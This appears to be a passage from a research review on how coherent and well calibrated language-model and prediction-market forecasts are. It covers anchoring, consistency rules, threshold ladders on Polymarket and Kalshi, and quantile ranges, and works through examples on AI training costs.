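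Anchoring could produce an effect of that size. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event a 40% chance and its opposite 60%, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104% and allow a guaranteed profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual figure. Detecting anchoring in people takes two randomly chosen groups, but an experimenter can test a model by attaching the same note to a question and its opposite. Any anchoring towards a number other than 50% then makes the two answers contradict each other.

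Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that a note about optimism might carry some information about the stock. But a forecaster who learns that the stock is more likely to rise should lower the chance of a fall by the same amount, so the answers should stay coherent.

### Contradictions in forecasts of real events

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had already looked for contradictions in forecasts of news events. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and used a model to write logically related versions. Each set of related questions tests one of ten consistency rules. The table shows the share of sets in which o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, broke the rule by a clear margin.

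| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

Answers to threshold questions about the same quantity have to obey the third rule. Models broke it less often than the other rules in the table, but it is also easier to satisfy. Someone who gives 60% for the lower threshold and 5% for the higher one obeys it even if both answers are badly wrong. When the thresholds are closer together, a smaller error is enough to break the rule.

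Paleka and colleagues also measure incoherence by a guaranteed profit, but their bettor trades against an automated market maker that pays according to the logarithm of the price. For an event with probability p whose opposite gets probability q:

Profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.010, the margin they used for a clear violation. Answers of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but they give 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 in both cases. The logarithmic measure is more sensitive for questions about remote thresholds, such as a tenfold jump in training cost.

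Among the models tested, more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. The correlation varied widely with the consistency rule. For the rule about conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions, while for the rule about opposites it was 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues note that stronger models are more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation.

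They then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Their program asked a model related questions and moved the answers to the nearest consistent set. The model became more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts were not reliably more accurate. This may be because a poor forecast can be made consistent and still be poor. For example, if a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, changing the answers to 45% and 55% is certain to improve the average Brier score, but only by 0.0025.

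### Ladders of thresholds on prediction markets

Prediction markets often split a question about a date or number into a ladder of contracts, one for each threshold. Each contract pays $1 if the outcome passes its threshold, so its price can be read as a probability. Traders can profit when these prices contradict each other.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) examined questions on the prediction market Polymarket that had a series of deadlines, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by a given date. A week before the strike of February 28, 2026, the contract for February 28 cost 20 cents, the one for March 31 cost 63 cents and the one for December 31 cost 75 cents. Such prices should never fall as the deadline moves later. AI Impacts uses the same format in its fixed-years questions.

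Fan and colleagues checked 282 ladders day by day, 12,573 cases in all, and found a later deadline priced more than 2 cents below an earlier one in only 0.6% of them. They left out contracts that had not traded in the previous three days, so such reversals may be more common among rarely traded contracts.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders elsewhere on Polymarket made about $40 million by exploiting inconsistent prices, both within single markets and across related ones. Their trades presumably help to keep the remaining inconsistencies small, but a survey has no traders to correct inconsistent answers.

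On the exchange Kalshi, traders can buy a ladder of separate contracts on whether monthly US inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3% or 0.4%. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) subtracts the price of each contract from the one below it to get the probability that inflation falls between the two thresholds. When some prices are out of date or contracts trade at different moments, a higher threshold can be priced slightly above a lower one, which makes the probability of that range negative. Angelini sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to total 100%, while Fan and colleagues average the prices that are out of order.

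The two repairs give different forecasts. Suppose contracts on a training cost above $1 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion trade at 60, 25 and 30 cents. Subtraction gives probabilities of 40% for a cost below $1 billion, 35% for $1–3 billion, −5% for $3–10 billion and 30% for more than $10 billion. Angelini's method puts the chance of a cost above $10 billion at 28.6%, and the averaging method puts it at 27.5%. A larger contradiction would widen the gap.

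The inflation ladders also contained information that a single best guess leaves out. The probabilities they implied for high inflation helped predict high readings, even when the ladder's average was close to economists' consensus. But an orderly ladder can still be a poor forecast. Polymarket prices were on the right side of 50% for only 56% of 208 geopolitical events one day before the first news report. Only about an eighth of the information in the deadline ladders concerned when an event would happen rather than whether it would.

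These studies cover wars and inflation. Contracts on benchmark scores probably attract fewer traders, so their prices could contradict each other more often.

### Ranges and quantiles from language models

A model that gives a whole range in one answer has fewer chances to contradict itself, but its range can still be too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) let 11 models search a collection of news articles, then asked them for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2. The models were overprecise, but less so than people in the experiments where 90% ranges contained the answer about half the time.

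The models widened their ranges when asked for 95% confidence instead of 90%, but not by enough, so the gap between their hit rates and the requested confidence level grew. When the question did not state a confidence level, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75% to 68%.

Models also did worse when the answer was a large number. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Forecasts of compute may have the same problem, because they run to 27 digits when written in operations. An organiser could ask for the exponent instead, or for a multiple of the current record. It is unknown whether this would help, because Qin and Andriushchenko did not ask for the same quantity in different units, and questions with large answers may be harder for other reasons.

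Each real question resolves only once, so checking the tails of a forecast takes many questions. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking 24 models about simulated worlds, including a city-building game and the strategy game FreeCiv. They paused each game, gave the models a written report, and replayed the game 1,000 times from that point. The share of replays in which an event happened served as its true probability.

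In yes-or-no questions about rare events in the city game, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average answers ranged from 5% to 30%. In the weighted-average model of partition dependence, these answers would correspond to a weight of 7% to 59% on an even split between yes and no. Part of the gap arises because Lee and colleagues picked events that turned out to be rare in the replays, and a forecaster who had read only the report could not have known which events those were.

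When asked for quantiles in FreeCiv, the models gave too little probability to high values. The range between their 5% and 95% points contained 22% to 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. At 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes were above the models' 75% point, compared with the 25% expected from a calibrated forecaster. For historical counts of measles cases in US states, 82% of outcomes were above the models' 75% point at 20 weeks.

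The models therefore gave unlikely events too much probability in one format and too little in the other, as people often do. The comparison between formats is loose, because the yes-or-no questions and the quantile questions concerned different quantities. The bots that matched professional forecasters on Metaculus had not shown a consistent weakness on numeric questions, but they use search and other aids, whereas Lee and colleagues set the models to their lowest level of reasoning.

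### Growth that stops

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the ranking of the models depended on how the forecasts were scored. The models answered paired questions about the same FreeCiv worlds, one yes-or-no and one asking for five quantiles. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index forecast better on the yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of 0.45), but worse by the CRPS on the quantile questions at the longest horizon (−0.42, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero).

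The scoring caused this, not the answer format. When Merrill and colleagues derived yes-or-no forecasts from the quantiles, the stronger models again did better. The difference came from the 90th percentile. Stronger models detected fast growth and raised their upper quantiles to match, so they missed by more when the growth stopped.

Two invented forecasts of training cost show how this happens. Both give a 75% chance that the cost exceeds $3 billion, but one has a 90th percentile of $10 billion and the other has a 90th percentile of $100 billion.

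| Actual cost | Brier score, "above $3 billion" (both) | Quantile score, 90% point at $10 billion | Quantile score, 90% point at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 0.06 | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| $60 billion | 0.06 | 90 | 8 |

The forecast with the high tail is much worse than the other if growth stops and much better if growth continues. The threshold question does not distinguish between the two forecasts in either case.

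Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation. In a controlled test with simulated epidemics, the stronger models did worse when exponential growth reversed, but better when the growth before the crash was linear. Telling the models what the numbers represented improved forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

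On FreeCiv, the later study by Lee and colleagues found the opposite, with stronger models giving better quantile forecasts at every horizon (the overall correlation was 0.59). It used different questions from the earlier study and scored forecasts against 1,000 replays on fixed scales. On measles, the two papers seem to disagree about whether the upper quantiles were too high or too low. Both could be right if most forecasts were too low and a few were far too high, since a few huge misses can dominate an average CRPS in natural units. Five of the models had average scores above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, which fits this explanation.

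Spending on AI training has grown in the way that misled these models, but it has not yet reversed. A model that extends the trend would have looked accurate on the questions that superforecasters got wrong in 2022. Its high upper quantiles would badly hurt its score only if spending fell.

### From models to people, and from stock returns to AI

People who answer several threshold questions in one sitting remember their earlier answers and usually see the questions on one page. This resembles the test in which GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events and incoherence almost vanished. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 3% of answers gave lower probabilities to later dates. Separate sessions more closely resemble a forecasting platform, where the same person may answer related questions weeks apart. People's answers also vary more between occasions than those of a model whose answers are 95% identical,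 so averaging repeated answers should help people more.

Andrews and Sarkar tested changes to the question on a single model, which they picked partly because it had been unusually coherent in early trials. They caution that the ranking of the 15 models might change if the questions were asked differently.

Stock returns are also an easy case. Sixty past returns give a rough probability for every bin, and a model that uses those frequencies as its forecast will be nearly coherent without using any information about the company. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, with guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure.

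Few estimates exist of what the largest training runs have cost, and the growth rate is disputed, so a language model may assume a different rate in each session. Suppose the record is $1 billion and the model is asked about the cost in two years. In one session, it estimates the probability of a cost above $8 billion and assumes growth of 2.4 times a year. In another, it estimates the probability of a cost above $10 billion and assumes 3.1 times. If it uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of two in both sessions, the first answer is 32% and the second is 48%. Epoch AI has published both growth rates, so each answer is defensible alone, but together they give the higher threshold a higher probability of being exceeded. This contradiction allows a guaranteed profit of 0.08, nearly 40 times the average for GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns.
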